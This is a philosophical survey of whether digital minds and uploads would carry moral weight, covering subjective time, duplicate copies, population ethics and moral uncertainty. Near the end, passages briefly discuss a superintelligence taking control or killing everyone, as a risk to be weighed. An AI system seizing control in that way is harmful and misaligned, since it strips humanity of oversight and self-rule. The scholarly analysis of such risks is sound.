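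Relationships might give some beings stronger claims on us than others. Shulman and Bostrom reply that digital minds could be our colleagues or advisers, and that we might have closer ties to them than to humans on the other side of the world. An upload who still rehearses with her old quartet has a closer relationship with its members than most living people do. In any case, nearly all the lives in the capacity estimates are so far in the future that nobody alive today has a relationship with them. If only our own relationships mattered, we would have to discount the biological and digital totals alike, so the ratio between them would not change.

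Even if moral status depends on embodied life, meaning life in a body that can go hungry, fall ill and die, an upload could still qualify. She could have a simulated body, and if she is conscious, her hunger could be as unpleasant as ours. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, compares uploads to very small children, because both depend for their survival on people who could withhold what they need. An upload might remain that dependent all her life, despite having an adult mind. So if need and vulnerability ground moral status, she would have it. A critic could insist on real metabolism, but grass has that too, so metabolism alone doesn't seem to be enough. If an upload feels pain, it is hard to see why her pain should matter less because it involves no living tissue.

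### Uncertain and unconscious minds

People who build brain emulations will have to decide how to treat them before anyone knows whether the emulations are conscious. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposes a principle of analogy for animals, which is to assume that an emulation could have the mental properties of the brain it copies and treat it accordingly. For example, a researcher who would give a mouse a painkiller before surgery should give an emulated mouse the simulated equivalent. Sandberg also says, in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, that a suffering human emulation would be as bad as a suffering human.

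This is sensible advice for a laboratory, where unnecessary care has few downsides and neglect could be cruel. But it is a rule for acting under uncertainty, not an estimate of what an emulation's life is worth. Someone who gives the violinist's emulation a 30% chance of being conscious could insist on full protection for her and still count her as 0.3 of a life in an expected-value calculation.

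That figure would be too low if status doesn't require consciousness. Shulman and Bostrom cite the philosopher Shelly Kagan, who discusses the moral status of AI systems that act as agents but have no experiences. The violinist's emulation might plan for months to learn a difficult concerto. If agency is enough for status, it could be wrong to thwart that plan even if the emulation felt no disappointment. It is hard to say which agents count, since a thermostat also acts, in a minimal sense, to reach a goal.

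Suppose someone gives this view a credence of 20%, and considers an unconscious emulation's life as valuable as a human's if the view is true. The emulation's expected weight rises from 0.3 to

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44.

The increase is modest for a faithful emulation. It could be much larger for designed programs that are capable agents but unlikely to be conscious.

### More welfare from the same resources

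Even if an upload and a human have equal moral status, one may have a better life than the other. Shulman and Bostrom describe two ways a digital mind's moral claims could exceed any human's. A super-beneficiary turns resources into welfare more efficiently than any human can, and a super-patient has a higher moral status than humans do.

A formula shows how super-beneficiaries differ from super-patients. The moral weight of a gain is s × w, where w is the welfare a being would gain from some resource and s is a weight for its moral status, set at 1 for humans. If a month's electricity would give a human 10 units of welfare, it might give a super-beneficiary with the same moral status 1,000. A super-patient might gain only 10 units, but with a status weight of 100, its gain would also have a moral weight of 1,000.

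Super-beneficiaries resemble the "utility monsters" that Robert Nozick described in 1974 as an objection to utilitarianism. Utility monsters gain so much from other people's sacrifices that the theory seems to require us to sacrifice everyone to them. Derek Parfit replied that a life millions of times better than the best human life is hard to imagine, though a very large population could have the same effect.

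Shulman and Bostrom list nine features that could make digital minds super-beneficiaries. Three of them, cheap reproduction, a low cost of living and high speed, mainly let the same resources support more years of life. The efficiency ratio already includes most of that advantage, so multiplying by the advantage again would double-count it. The other six could raise welfare per year of life.

Pleasure is the simplest case. Evolution gave humans boredom, tolerance and satiety, which wear down most enjoyments. Engineers could leave these out of a designed mind and might also make its pleasures more intense than any of ours. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution had more reason to produce extreme pain than extreme pleasure. A few moments in a fire can destroy all of an animal's future chances to reproduce, while no single meal or mating brings nearly as much reproductive benefit per second.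 A designed mind might therefore enjoy pleasures as strong as our worst agonies.

One objection is that pleasure may have a ceiling, reached when it takes up all of a mind's attention. Shulman and Bostrom answer that a larger mind might still contain a greater amount of such pleasure. But the same engineering could produce extraordinary misery, so this potential adds value only if people use it well.

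Other theories measure welfare by whether someone gets what they want. A designer could then create a mind that wants only for at least fourteen stars to exist. Satisfying it would take almost no resources, since its wish has already come true. Many philosophers would exclude a preference this pointless, just as they exclude an obsession with counting blades of grass. Shulman and Bostrom think virtual worlds could still produce welfare with few resources by satisfying preferences for love, knowledge and achievement.

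Making preferences stronger is harder than making them easier to satisfy. Economists represent a person's preferences with a utility function u, but any function a × u + b, where a is positive, represents the same choices. Multiplying u by a million therefore doesn't make anyone want anything more. To compare two minds, we need a common scale, and some proposals give every agent equal weight. That prevents any mind from dominating through the strength of its preferences, but it may give a digital thermostat as much weight as a person.

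According to objective-list theories, some of the value that knowledge, friendship and achievement add to a life doesn't depend on how the person feels about them. A digital mind might know more than any human, keep more close friends for longer, and finish projects too intricate for us to attempt. If welfare instead consists in flourishing as the kind of being one is, it is less clear what superhuman welfare would mean.

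The size of a mind also matters. Suppose welfare is proportional to cᵏ, where c is the cost of running a mind, and let a human-sized mind have a cost and a welfare of 1. If k is ½, a mind that costs a hundredth as much has a tenth of the welfare, so replacing one human-sized mind with a hundred of these smaller ones raises total welfare from 1 to 10 for the same cost. If k is 2, a single mind that costs a hundred times as much has a welfare of 10,000, compared with 100 for a hundred human-sized minds, which cost the same in total. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a suspicious coincidence if minds of exactly our size produced the most welfare for a given cost.

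Sebo (2023), in *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, assumes that animals with larger brains tend to have a greater capacity for welfare, but he doubts that this capacity is a simple function of neuron count. If it grows less than proportionally with neuron count (k is less than one), the best use of a star might be to power a vast number of tiny minds, and a count of human-sized lives would understate the welfare the star could support.

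Faithful uploads would benefit least from all this. The violinist's upload would escape arthritis, but she would get bored as easily as the original did and care about the same things. Removing those limits might turn her into someone else. Super-beneficiaries are therefore likely to be designed minds or heavily altered uploads. For other uploads, a human level of welfare is a reasonable starting point if they live in decent conditions.

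### Who would have a claim to the resources?

If super-beneficiaries existed, a utilitarian who expected everyone to comply would give them everything and let humanity perish once humans were no longer useful. Most other theories don't demand this, but Shulman and Bostrom argue that even ordinary principles of fairness would create problems. Suppose a government paid everyone a universal basic income, and digital minds had as strong a claim to it as humans. The digital minds could multiply until an equal payment was too small to keep a human alive. If officials instead spent the money where it did the most good, they might have to choose a year of life for a digital mind over a day for a human.

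The philosopher Nicholas Agar sees such claims as a reason not to create such beings. His argument is based on human interests, so it is compatible with super-beneficiaries' lives being extremely valuable. Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise, giving 99.99% of resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. A total utilitarian would find this about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Humans might find it more than 90% as good as keeping everything, because digital minds would make the world so rich that even a tiny share would exceed what humanity has now. The harder problem is making the arrangement last once humans are vastly outnumbered.

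One solution would be to design digital minds that want to uphold the agreement. Shulman and Bostrom worry about this because many people would object to parents who engineered their children's values in such detail, even if the children grew up to approve.

### Could a digital mind have higher status than a human?

Kagan thinks the weight of a being's interests depends on its psychological capacities. On his view, a mouse's pain may matter less than an equally intense human pain because the mouse's capacities are less developed. If those capacities include self-awareness and the ability to plan a life, a digital mind could have them to a greater degree than any human, and perhaps have a higher moral status.

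Opponents reply that humans have full moral status, which nothing can exceed. They can point out that humans differ greatly in intelligence and foresight, yet few people think a brilliant planner's headache matters more than anyone else's. This suggests that above some threshold, extra ability makes no difference to moral status.

A defender of higher status could ask why the threshold should lie just below the human level, and whether another might lie above it. Intuitions about existing beings can't easily settle this, since none of those beings has superhuman capacities. The question matters little for uploads, whose capacities would be roughly those of the people they came from. Shulman and Bostrom rely mostly on the less controversial assumption that digital minds could have at least human status, because a large number of equals is enough to create enormous claims.

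### Does a faster life contain more welfare?

Suppose the violinist's upload runs a thousand times faster than a brain. She would live through a thousand years of subjective time while her living friends lived through one. Shulman and Bostrom think subjective time is the right measure of how much welfare she gains, so she could gain a thousand years' worth in one calendar year.

This view starts from the thought that a life goes well or badly from the point of view of the person living it. *Welfare and Felt Duration* (Mogensen, 2023) gives an example that many people find convincing. Tiny probes record everything in Simone's nervous system from birth to death. Engineers later use the recordings to simulate her whole life on computers, once in less than an hour and once over several decades. If the simulations are conscious, both have the same experiences in the same order, and neither could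 tell how fast her computer was running. Their pleasures and pains therefore seem to add the same amount to their welfare.

Mogensen doubts that felt duration explains this. He distinguishes how long an experience feels from how long someone believes it lasted. A patient who is in pain for six minutes but thinks it lasted five is no better off for being mistaken. Felt duration must therefore be part of the experience itself, and he examines two accounts of what it might be.

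On one account, people in car crashes often report that time slowed down because their thoughts sped up, which made outside events seem slow by comparison. But a pain doesn't become worse just because the sufferer is thinking quickly relative to the world. Fast thinking might make the pain more intense, or distract from it, but then the intensity would matter rather than the speed itself.

On the other account, experience comes in frames, like a film, and more frames per second mean more felt time. People watching a spinning disc in steady light sometimes see it turn backwards, as wheels do on film, which is some evidence for frames. But a mind without frames also seems possible, and its pain would surely be worse if it lasted longer, even with no frames to count.

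The number of frames might matter if we are unconscious in the gaps between them. If each conscious moment lasts x milliseconds and each gap y milliseconds, packing in more moments of the same length can increase the time spent in pain by at most a factor of 1 + y/x, because then no gaps are left to fill. If moments and gaps were equally long, the limit would be two. For the limit to be a thousand, we would have to be unconscious for 99.9% of our waking lives. Mogensen adds that on this explanation clock time is what matters after all, since the pain is worse because it takes up more clock time.

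He also challenges the example of Simone. To call the fast and slow lives indistinguishable, we have to compare them moment by moment. If we match moments by the clock, the lives differ, because one Simone is still a newborn when the other is already old. If we match them by subjective time, we assume what the example was meant to show. If we allow any matching, we get the wrong result in another case. A mind with almost no memory feels a constant pain for one second, and a similar mind feels it for two. Every moment of the shorter pain can be paired with an identical moment of the longer one, but the longer pain still seems worse.

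A defender of subjective time could instead point out that both of Simone's simulations perform the same computation. Mogensen replies that standard models of computation specify the order of the steps but not how long they take, and that this is a known limitation of the models rather than a discovery about minds.

He concludes only that clock time is a more plausible measure than it first appears. He also takes seriously the possibility that neither clock time nor felt duration is fundamental, and that the value of an experience depends on some deeper property that reruns of the same computation might share. If so, someone could accept his criticism of felt duration and still hold that fast and slow runs of Simone's life are equally valuable.

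That would be enough for the capacity figures, which measure how much of a life a computer has run, not how slowly time seems to pass. If the fast upload's surroundings run at the same speed as she does, her day will feel no longer than an ordinary one.

### Speed against numbers

Measuring by clock time also has an awkward consequence when computing power is limited. Faster minds each need proportionally more computing power, so fewer can run at once. Their total subjective time stays the same, but the total clock time their experiences fill falls. The next table shows this for a computer that can run a thousand minds at brain speed.

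| Speed relative to a brain | Minds at once | Subjective years per clock year | Clock years of experience per clock year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 |

If welfare depends on subjective time, the speed at which minds run makes no difference to total welfare for a given amount of computation. If it depends on clock time, the best policy is to run as many minds as possible as slowly as possible. A civilisation could then multiply its welfare a thousandfold without any extra computation, by slowing every happy mind until a single thought took an hour. It could also make torture almost harmless by speeding up the victim's mind. Both results count heavily against using clock time alone, though the argument about Simone doesn't establish what should replace it.

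In practice, speeding up a mind and running more minds don't cost quite the same. According to Hanson, whom Shulman and Bostrom cite, doubling a mind's speed would need close to twice the hardware budget up to speeds far above a brain's, but the cost would rise more steeply near the limits of the technology. Running many slow minds requires more memory than running a few fast ones, because each mind has to be stored.

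On Bostrom's 2003 assumptions, the Virgo Supercluster could run 10³⁸ minds at brain speed. If they all ran a thousand times faster, the same computing power would support only 10³⁵. Someone who measures welfare in clock time would then cut the digital total by a factor of a thousand, but it would still be 10¹² times the biological population of 10²³.

Speed can matter for another reason to people who care more about those who already exist than about creating new people. A faster computer gives an existing upload more subjective years before any given date, while creating more minds benefits only the new ones.

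### Do identical copies count separately?

If a computer runs the violinist's upload in a virtual concert hall, and a second computer runs the same program with the same inputs, both go through exactly the same states. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether this produces two streams of experience or one. Duplication is the view that there are two, which feel exactly alike. Unification is the view that there is only one, which happens to have two physical bases. (Whether the two runs are the same person is a separate matter.)

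Bostrom defends Duplication mainly by considering pain. If Unification were true, copying a brain in agony would add no suffering, and torturing someone would do no harm if an exact copy of the resulting brain state already existed elsewhere. If the universe is infinite, as some cosmological evidence suggests, every possible human brain state almost certainly occurs somewhere whatever we do. Unification would then imply that we could never add a pain or a pleasure to the world.

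Unification would also weaken scientific evidence. In a universe large enough to contain every possible observation, some astronomers measure the temperature of the background radiation left over from the Big Bang as 3.1 kelvins, even though it is about 2.7. We can trust our own reading because accurate readings are far more common than mistaken ones. But if identical experiences count only once, the number of accurate readings no longer outweighs the few mistakes.

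Oddly, your consciousness would also depend on events in distant galaxies. Your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it entered a state that had never occurred anywhere before, and stop at 10:34, when it entered one that had.

Zuboff (1990) argues the other side in *One Self*. He imagines two duplicates lying next to each other while someone exchanges small pieces of their bodies, one at a time. No single exchange seems to move either person, yet by the end they have apparently swapped places. Zuboff concludes that one person occupied both places all along. Bostrom replies that the story can be described just as easily with two streams of experience throughout. The story may raise a puzzle about who is who, but it doesn't reduce the number of experiences.

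### When one mind becomes two

Duplication raises a further problem, because engineers could turn one computer into two gradually. Bostrom imagines splitting every wire in a computer lengthwise. Drawing an imaginary line along each wire changes nothing. Inserting an insulator along that line through every component creates two complete computers, and moving them apart makes no further difference. The second mind must therefore appear when the insulator goes in. Before that, if one half of a wire were blocked, current would flow through the other half, but afterwards each half would respond independently to its own inputs.

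The engineers might insulate only some of the components. If each pair of duplicated parts feeds into a shared connection before the next step, there is still only one mind, because a single logic gate is too simple to have experiences. If a large enough section runs separately for long enough, it produces a second copy of part of the experience. For example, the upload might have one stream of thoughts and two identical streams of sound.

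This matters for any system with backups. A data centre might run an upload on three machines, compare their results after every operation, and pass on the majority answer. On Bostrom's account, this looks more like one mind with spare parts than three minds. If the machines ran separately for a day between comparisons, Duplication would imply three streams of experience for that day.

Bostrom also considers a computer whose logic gates each give the right output with a probability of 99%, but by luck all work correctly for a whole run. The computer would be conscious if its gates were perfect, but if their outputs were random, the same sequence of states would be an accident and would produce no experience. Bostrom finds it implausible that experience switches off at some exact level of reliability, so he suggests that its quantity falls smoothly as the gates become less reliable. A system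 could then contain 0.85 of a mind. If the quantity of a pain fell from 1 to 0.3, it would feel the same to the sufferer, but there would be less of it, just as there is less pain when one person has a headache than when two do.

We could instead say that it is indeterminate whether such a system has a mind. Either way, this probably has little effect on the capacity figures, because real computers have such reliable parts that they clearly run their programs as intended.

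### A million runs

To see what is at stake, suppose a company runs the violinist's upload on a million computers for one subjective year.

In one version, every run receives the same inputs and stays identical until the end. Duplication implies that the company has produced a million years of experience, while Unification implies that it has produced only one year. Under Unification, the project has added nothing if the recording of an earlier run already went through the same experiences.

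In the other version, the runs are identical for the first day, after which each upload goes to a different job. Duplication again gives a million years, or 365 million days. Under Unification, the million first days count as one, and the remaining 364 days count separately for each upload:

1 + 364 × 1,000,000 = 364,000,001 days.

That is about 997,000 years, a loss of less than 0.3%. If the uploads lived for a century, the loss would be about 0.003%.

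Duplication therefore leaves the headline numbers unchanged, and Unification lowers them substantially only if people run many copies in lockstep. Employers would have little reason to do so, since the copies would all produce the same work. A civilisation that wanted as much happiness as possible might search for the best possible life and then run only copies of it. If each life in Newberry's digital Solar System were one of a million identical runs, Unification would reduce his 10²³ lives per century to 10¹⁷, fewer than the 2 × 10¹⁹ biological people he thinks the same system could support.

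The effect would be more drastic in an infinite universe, where unification would imply that every possible human experience exists anyway, so adding any life, biological or digital, would have no value. Few people who accept the capacity argument could accept this conclusion.

One could also agree that two identical runs contain twice the experience of one but deny that they are twice as valuable. *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, an online discussion, raises this possibility using a choice about survival. Suppose there are a hundred identical copies of the violinist. One policy is certain to destroy 99 of them. Another has a 99% chance of destroying them all and a 1% chance of sparing them all. The expected number of survivors is one under both policies, but many people would prefer to be sure that one survives. The discussion leaves open whether that preference comes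 from a partial belief in Unification or the idea that extra copies are worth less. Ordinary risk aversion could also explain it.

### What "one life" has to mean

The capacity figures measure value only if each digital life represents a fixed amount of it. This requires assuming that each life lasts about a century of subjective time, has human moral status and the welfare of a decent human life, and is a stream of experience that counts separately from every other. Readers who reject some of these assumptions can still use the figures by adjusting them.

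Newberry's figures for the Solar System give digital minds an advantage of about 5,000 to one over biological people. The advantage falls to 1,250 to one if uploads would have half the welfare of humans and each would run in lockstep with a duplicate that adds no value, since each assumption halves the digital total. If welfare is also measured by clock time rather than subjective time, and uploads would run a thousand times faster than brains, the advantage almost disappears, at 1.25 to one. The same adjustments would reduce Bostrom's 2003 ratio from 10¹⁵ to 2.5 × 10¹¹.

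The capacity figures also don't show how long each life lasts. A century of subjective time counts the same whether it belongs to one upload who lives for a hundred years or to 36,500 copies that each work for a day before their owner deletes them. Shulman and Bostrom think economic pressure could lead owners to delete older minds often and replace them with newer versions. Such minds would be mature from the start and able to live for a very long time, so an early death might deprive them of a great deal.

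How much an upload loses by being deleted might depend on what survives. Sandberg told Live Science that an emulation could have a partial death, in which it is restored from a backup and loses only the memories formed since. If a copy shares all but one day of its memories with others that continue, its deletion might be closer to forgetting a day than to dying. But someone who regards each deletion as a full death would count 36,500 deaths in what the capacity figures record as a single life.

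## Does adding more good lives make the future better?

Suppose every upload in the capacity figures would have a good life that counts as much as a human's. Premise 5 is that more of these lives would make the future better. Philosophers have developed several theories on which they wouldn't, or on which the improvement soon becomes negligible.

### Ranking two futures

Suppose ten billion people each have a welfare of 80, on a scale where a life at zero is neither good nor bad for the person living it. Without making themselves worse off, they could create 10¹⁴ uploads, as many as Newberry thinks the Earth's sunlight could support. Each upload would have a welfare of 5, so its life would be worth living but far from excellent.

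The total view adds up everyone's welfare, and the average view divides that total by the number of people. A critical-level view subtracts a fixed amount from each person's welfare before adding, so a life below that level makes the world worse even if it is good for the person living it. Someone who is neutral about new lives thinks creating a good life makes the world neither better nor worse, so they consider only the ten billion.

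| View | Without the uploads | With the uploads | Effect of adding them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 8 × 10¹¹ | 5.008 × 10¹⁴ | Much better |
| Average | 80 | 5.01 | Much worse |
| Critical level of 3 | 7.7 × 10¹¹ | 2.008 × 10¹⁴ | Much better |
| Critical level of 10 | 7 × 10¹¹ | −4.993 × 10¹⁴ | Much worse |
| Neutrality | Ten billion people at 80 | Ten billion people at 80 | Neither better nor worse |

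On the average view, adding happier uploads would make the future better, but not in proportion to their number. If each had a welfare of 90, a trillion of them would raise the average from 80 to 89.9, and a hundred times as many would raise it only to 89.999. Value does grow in proportion to numbers on the total view, and on a critical-level view if the new lives are above the critical level.

Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, call these two views additive, because each life contributes to the total independently of the others. They show that even the average view behaves like an additive one if our choices leave a large enough background population unaffected. Suppose N beings have an average welfare of a. Adding n lives with a welfare of w changes the average by

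n × (w − a) ÷ (N + n).

When n is much smaller than N, this is almost proportional to n, as on a critical-level view with a critical level of a. If 10¹⁸ animals had already lived with an average welfare of 2, adding uploads with a welfare of 5 would raise the average, and adding twice as many would raise it by about twice as much. Tarsney and Thomas think real background populations may be large enough for this to matter. But if the background average were above 5, adding more of these uploads would make things worse. The resemblance to a critical-level view ends once the new lives are about as numerous as the background population, which might happen if digital minds spread over many galaxies.

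### The Repugnant Conclusion

The best-known objection to the total view is Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion. *Population Ethics*, an online guide, explains that the total view implies that for any world there is a better one in which nobody's life is more than barely worth living. For example, a trillion lives at a welfare of 1 total 10¹², while ten billion lives at 80 total only 8 × 10¹¹. *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* points out that this is a problem for non-utilitarians too. The comparison assumes that all other values are roughly equal, so it affects anyone who thinks welfare matters at least in that case.

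If uploads were easy to copy, the thought experiment would become a practical choice. Suppose a data centre could run either a million uploads at a welfare of 80 or, with the same computing power, 100 million at a welfare of 1. On the total view, the larger population would be better, because its total welfare is 100 million rather than 80 million. If the data centre could run only 50 million uploads at a welfare of 1, the smaller population would be better. The total view therefore favours whichever kind of life produces more welfare per unit of computation.

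For faithful uploads, rich lives would probably be the better choice. If virtual environments need as little computing power as Bostrom assumed, moving the violinist from a concert hall to an empty room would save very little of it. The choice is harder for designed minds, since much smaller ones might need far less computing power and still have lives barely worth living. Competition could also fill computers with uploads living poor lives, regardless of what philosophers recommend.

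It is hard to reject the Repugnant Conclusion without giving up another claim that seems obvious. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by the philosopher William MacAskill, discusses Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox, which can be illustrated with the same ten billion people.

1. Start with ten billion people at 80.
2. Raise them all to 81 and add 10¹⁴ uploads at 1. Everyone who already existed is better off and the new lives are good, so this seems no worse.
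3. Keep the same individuals but give them all a welfare of 1.1. The average rises slightly, from about 1.008, and everyone is now equal, so this seems better.

The resulting vast population of barely good lives is better than the original ten billion excellent ones. In *Population axiology*, Greaves (2017) surveys proofs that no theory can satisfy all the principles on various lists like this one. She suggests that choosing a theory comes down to choosing which intuition to give up.

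Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, accepts the Repugnant Conclusion. He thinks four arguments support it, while its opponents rely on a bare intuition, which several factors may distort. Scale is plausibly one of them, since hardly anyone can picture the difference between ten billion lives and 100 trillion.

The alternatives also have unwelcome results. With a critical level of 10, adding one life of torture at a welfare of −100 lowers the value of the world by 110, while adding a hundred good lives at 5 lowers it by 500, so adding the tortured life would be better. Spears and a co-author argue that earlier attempts to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion depend on inessential details of how philosophers state it. The average view, for instance, avoids Parfit's version, but if 10²⁰ beings elsewhere had an average welfare of −10, adding 10¹⁴ lives at 1 would raise the average over a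 thousand times as much as adding ten billion lives at 80.

### Who would extinction be bad for?

On a person-affecting view, one outcome is worse than another only if it is worse for someone. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) summarises this view as caring about "making lives good but not about making good lives". If humanity dies out, the uploads who would have lived never exist, so extinction isn't worse for any of them.

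Extinction would still be terrible for the people it killed. Bostrom estimated in 2003 that sudden extinction would take an average of 40 years from each person alive. For eight billion people, that is 320 billion years of life. He thought a loss of that size was comparable to the losses from poverty, hunger and disease, so it would be very important but wouldn't outweigh everything else. This calculation doesn't depend on whether the universe could hold 10²³ people or 10³⁸ digital minds.

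The philosopher John Broome identified a difficulty for the neutrality behind this view. Suppose we could create an upload with a welfare of 5 or the same upload with a welfare of 50. If creating her left the world exactly as good as before in either case, the two outcomes would be equally good, even though she is better off at 50. Defenders of neutrality therefore have to say that worlds with and without her are incomparable rather than equally good, and that the same is true of futures with and without 10¹⁴ uploads.

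Digital capacity matters again if people alive today could become uploads. Computing power that might have supported new lives could then extend existing ones, which Bostrom thought might last billions of subjective years. If each of eight billion people had a 1% chance of gaining a billion years, the total expected gain would be 8 × 10¹⁶ years, or 250,000 times the loss he attributed to extinction. This assumes that each upload would be the same person as the original, and that a person's billionth year would be worth as much as her fiftieth. Bostrom noted that great wealth today seems to add little to welfare, but he saw no clear reason to expect the same of longer lives and greater mental powers.

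This possibility gives speed much more weight than the total view does. After a ten-million-year delay, the stars would still be there, but everyone alive today would have died. About 62 million people die each year, or nearly 0.8% of the population. If the technology would give survivors enormously long lives, a year's delay is worthwhile for existing people only if it improves the odds of a safe outcome by about the same proportion.

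Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, examines this trade-off for artificial intelligence that far exceeds human abilities, which might cure ageing or kill everyone. His simplest model compares 40 more years of life without superintelligence to 1,400 with it. The longer figure assumes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If x is the risk that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it immediately increases life expectancy as long as

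(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or x is below about 97%. Bostrom leaves out uploading with backup copies to keep the estimate conservative. If uploading extended life to a million years, the threshold would rise to 99.996%.

A longer life raises the value of success more than it raises the value of haste. When Bostrom assumes that safety improves over time, the best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high and progress is slow. He finds that further improving life after superintelligence has a limited effect on this timing, because the main concern becomes living to see it. The best delay is somewhat longer if extra years are valued less as life gets longer.

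In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. The paper's 97% threshold is hard to accept. In expected years of life, a 97% chance of killing everyone is equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain and giving each survivor 1,400 years, and few would agree to that exchange. Bostrom says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In the online version, he adds that he set aside the impersonal perspective, which includes future generations, and that other factors would also affect the best timing overall.

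### Diminishing returns and variety

On some theories, extra good lives always add value, but less and less as the population grows. Suppose a future's value were the base-10 logarithm of the number of good lives in it. Bostrom estimated in 2003 that the Virgo Supercluster could support 10²³ humans or 10³⁸ digital minds. Futures with those populations would have values of 23 and 38, so the digital future would be worth about 65% more than the biological one instead of 10¹⁵ times as much.

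A strict upper bound on value can reduce the advantage further, depending on how quickly value approaches the bound as the population grows. For example, if the value of N good lives is N ÷ (N + K), it rises towards 1 as N increases and reaches one half when N equals K.

| Population at half the maximum value (K) | Value of 10²³ humans | Value of 10³⁸ digital minds | Digital advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
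| 10¹² | Almost 1 | Almost 1 | Negligible |
| 10²³ | 0.5 | Almost 1 | 2 times |
| 10³⁰ | 10⁻⁷ | Almost 1 | 10⁷ times |
| 10⁴⁵ | 10⁻²² | 10⁻⁷ | 10¹⁵ times |

MacAskill derives an upper bound from the value of variety. He thinks a world of many different excellent lives would be better than one filled with copies of the same life. Nearly every existing theory instead implies that a civilisation with digital minds should find the kind of life that yields the most welfare from given resources and copy it endlessly. He compares this to choosing a life for oneself, where most of us would not want to relive one perfect moment forever, even if we never got bored.

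His Saturation View represents each possible type of experience as a point on a colour wheel. Each good experience lights up its own point and the area around it, but every area has a maximum brightness. The value of a world depends on how much of the wheel is lit and how brightly. In a simplified version with nine types, repeating one experience without limit never raises the value to 6, while a varied world can approach 9.

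This blocks step 3 of the Mere Addition Paradox, which replaces varied, excellent lives with barely good ones. But it works only if barely good experiences can light no more than a small part of the wheel. MacAskill admits that one defence of this assumption is that it avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. A reader also asked in Forethought's newsletter why brightness should have a maximum, rather than growing ever more slowly like a logarithm.

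Uploads would still count for a great deal on the Saturation View. MacAskill says in *The Saturation View: responses to the comments* that a second identical life adds almost as much value as the first. He suggests that it might take trillions of trillions of trillions (10³⁶) of near-copies to get more than halfway to the limit for one type of life. If so, 10¹⁴ uploads on Earth would be worth nearly as much as they are on the total view. But variety would matter more than numbers in a future that filled a supercluster. MacAskill thinks that even a wide range of human-like lives might produce only a small fraction of the possible value, so digital minds might contribute most by having experiences that no biological human could have.

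Elliott Thornley objects that replacing copies of the best life with more varied ones makes some lives worse and nobody's life better. MacAskill replies that a person who chooses a varied life also gives up the best possible experience at many moments, yet the life as a whole is better. The analogy is weaker for separate people, because nobody lives all the varied lives and enjoys the contrast. Another objection is that in an infinite universe, every kind of good life may already contribute all the value it can, so nothing we do could add more. MacAskill prefers to count improvements in such a universe as infinitely small but real.

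### Is one additive component enough?

Bostrom anticipated theories of this kind in 2003. He argued that his conclusion holds even if part of what is good, such as diversity, has diminishing returns, as long as another significant part keeps growing with the number of lives.

The arithmetic supports him. Suppose variety can contribute at most 10²⁰ units of value, and each good life adds another billionth of a unit. A biological supercluster of 10²³ people would be worth at most about 10²⁰ units, of which the number of lives would contribute 10¹⁴. With 10³⁸ digital minds, the number of lives alone would contribute 10²⁹ units, making the digital future worth at least a billion times as much.

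A strict upper bound on total value violates Bostrom's condition. If no world can be worth more than 10²⁰ units, no part of its value can keep growing in proportion to population. He could still argue that the bound is too high to matter, as in the last row of the table. But someone who accepts a bound because more copies eventually seem pointless has no reason to set it so high that no physically possible population could reach it. The average view and strict neutrality also fail the condition, since neither gives extra lives value in their own right.

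### Can the case survive without the total view?

Greaves and MacAskill concede that if preventing extinction were the only way to benefit the far future, their case might depend on controversial views such as the total view. But they argue that we can also influence how well future lives go. Their main example is an artificial superintelligence that takes control, or that lets an authoritarian ruler make his ideology permanent. The population would be large either way, so preventing this would improve lives rather than add them, which is good according to nearly every theory. Greaves and colleagues give the same answer to people with person-affecting views, and also cite climate change.

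This is a good defence of longtermism, but it supports only part of the argument from digital lives. Suppose a future will contain 10¹⁸ digital minds whatever we do, and we can raise their welfare from 5 to 50. On the total view, that is worth ten thousand times as much as the same improvement for 10¹⁴ biological people. The same is true on a person-affecting view that matches people across the two outcomes, even if they have different identities. On the average view, each improvement is worth 45 points, so the number of digital minds makes no difference.

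The defence also requires the population to be about the same size in both outcomes. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that after a takeover the workforce might consist almost entirely of AI systems, and they think these systems would plausibly have moral status. If the systems had neither experiences nor moral status, there would be few or no lives to improve after the takeover. How bad the takeover was would then depend mostly on the lives that never existed, so premise 5 would be essential again.

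### Acting under moral uncertainty

Someone unsure which of these views is right could treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. For each option, she would multiply its value on each theory by how likely she thinks that theory is to be right, then add the results. Greaves and Ord show in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* that as the number of lives at stake grows, this method increasingly favours whatever the total and critical-level views recommend, even for someone who thinks those views are unlikely to be right.

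The ten billion people and their uploads show how this happens. To compare the total and average views in a common unit, suppose both give a value of 1 to raising one existing person's welfare by one point. Adding 10¹⁴ uploads at 5 is then worth 5 × 10¹⁴ on the total view. On the average view, adding them lowers average welfare by about 75 points, which is as bad as taking 75 points from each of the ten billion people, a loss of 7.5 × 10¹¹. A credence of 0.15% in the total view is therefore enough to favour adding the uploads, even if the rest goes to the average view. With 10¹⁸ uploads, the gain is ten thousand times as large but the loss barely changes, so a credence of 0.000015% is enough.

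A large number of future lives does not settle which additive view should prevail. Someone who splits her credence equally between the total view and a critical level of 10 should act as if the critical level were 5. Adding the 10¹⁴ uploads at welfare level 5 would then have no expected value, and adding slightly less happy ones would make the future worse in expectation. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, points out that views that give bad lives more weight than good ones can also have unlimited stakes, so a small credence in one of them might outweigh the total view if the future contained enough suffering.

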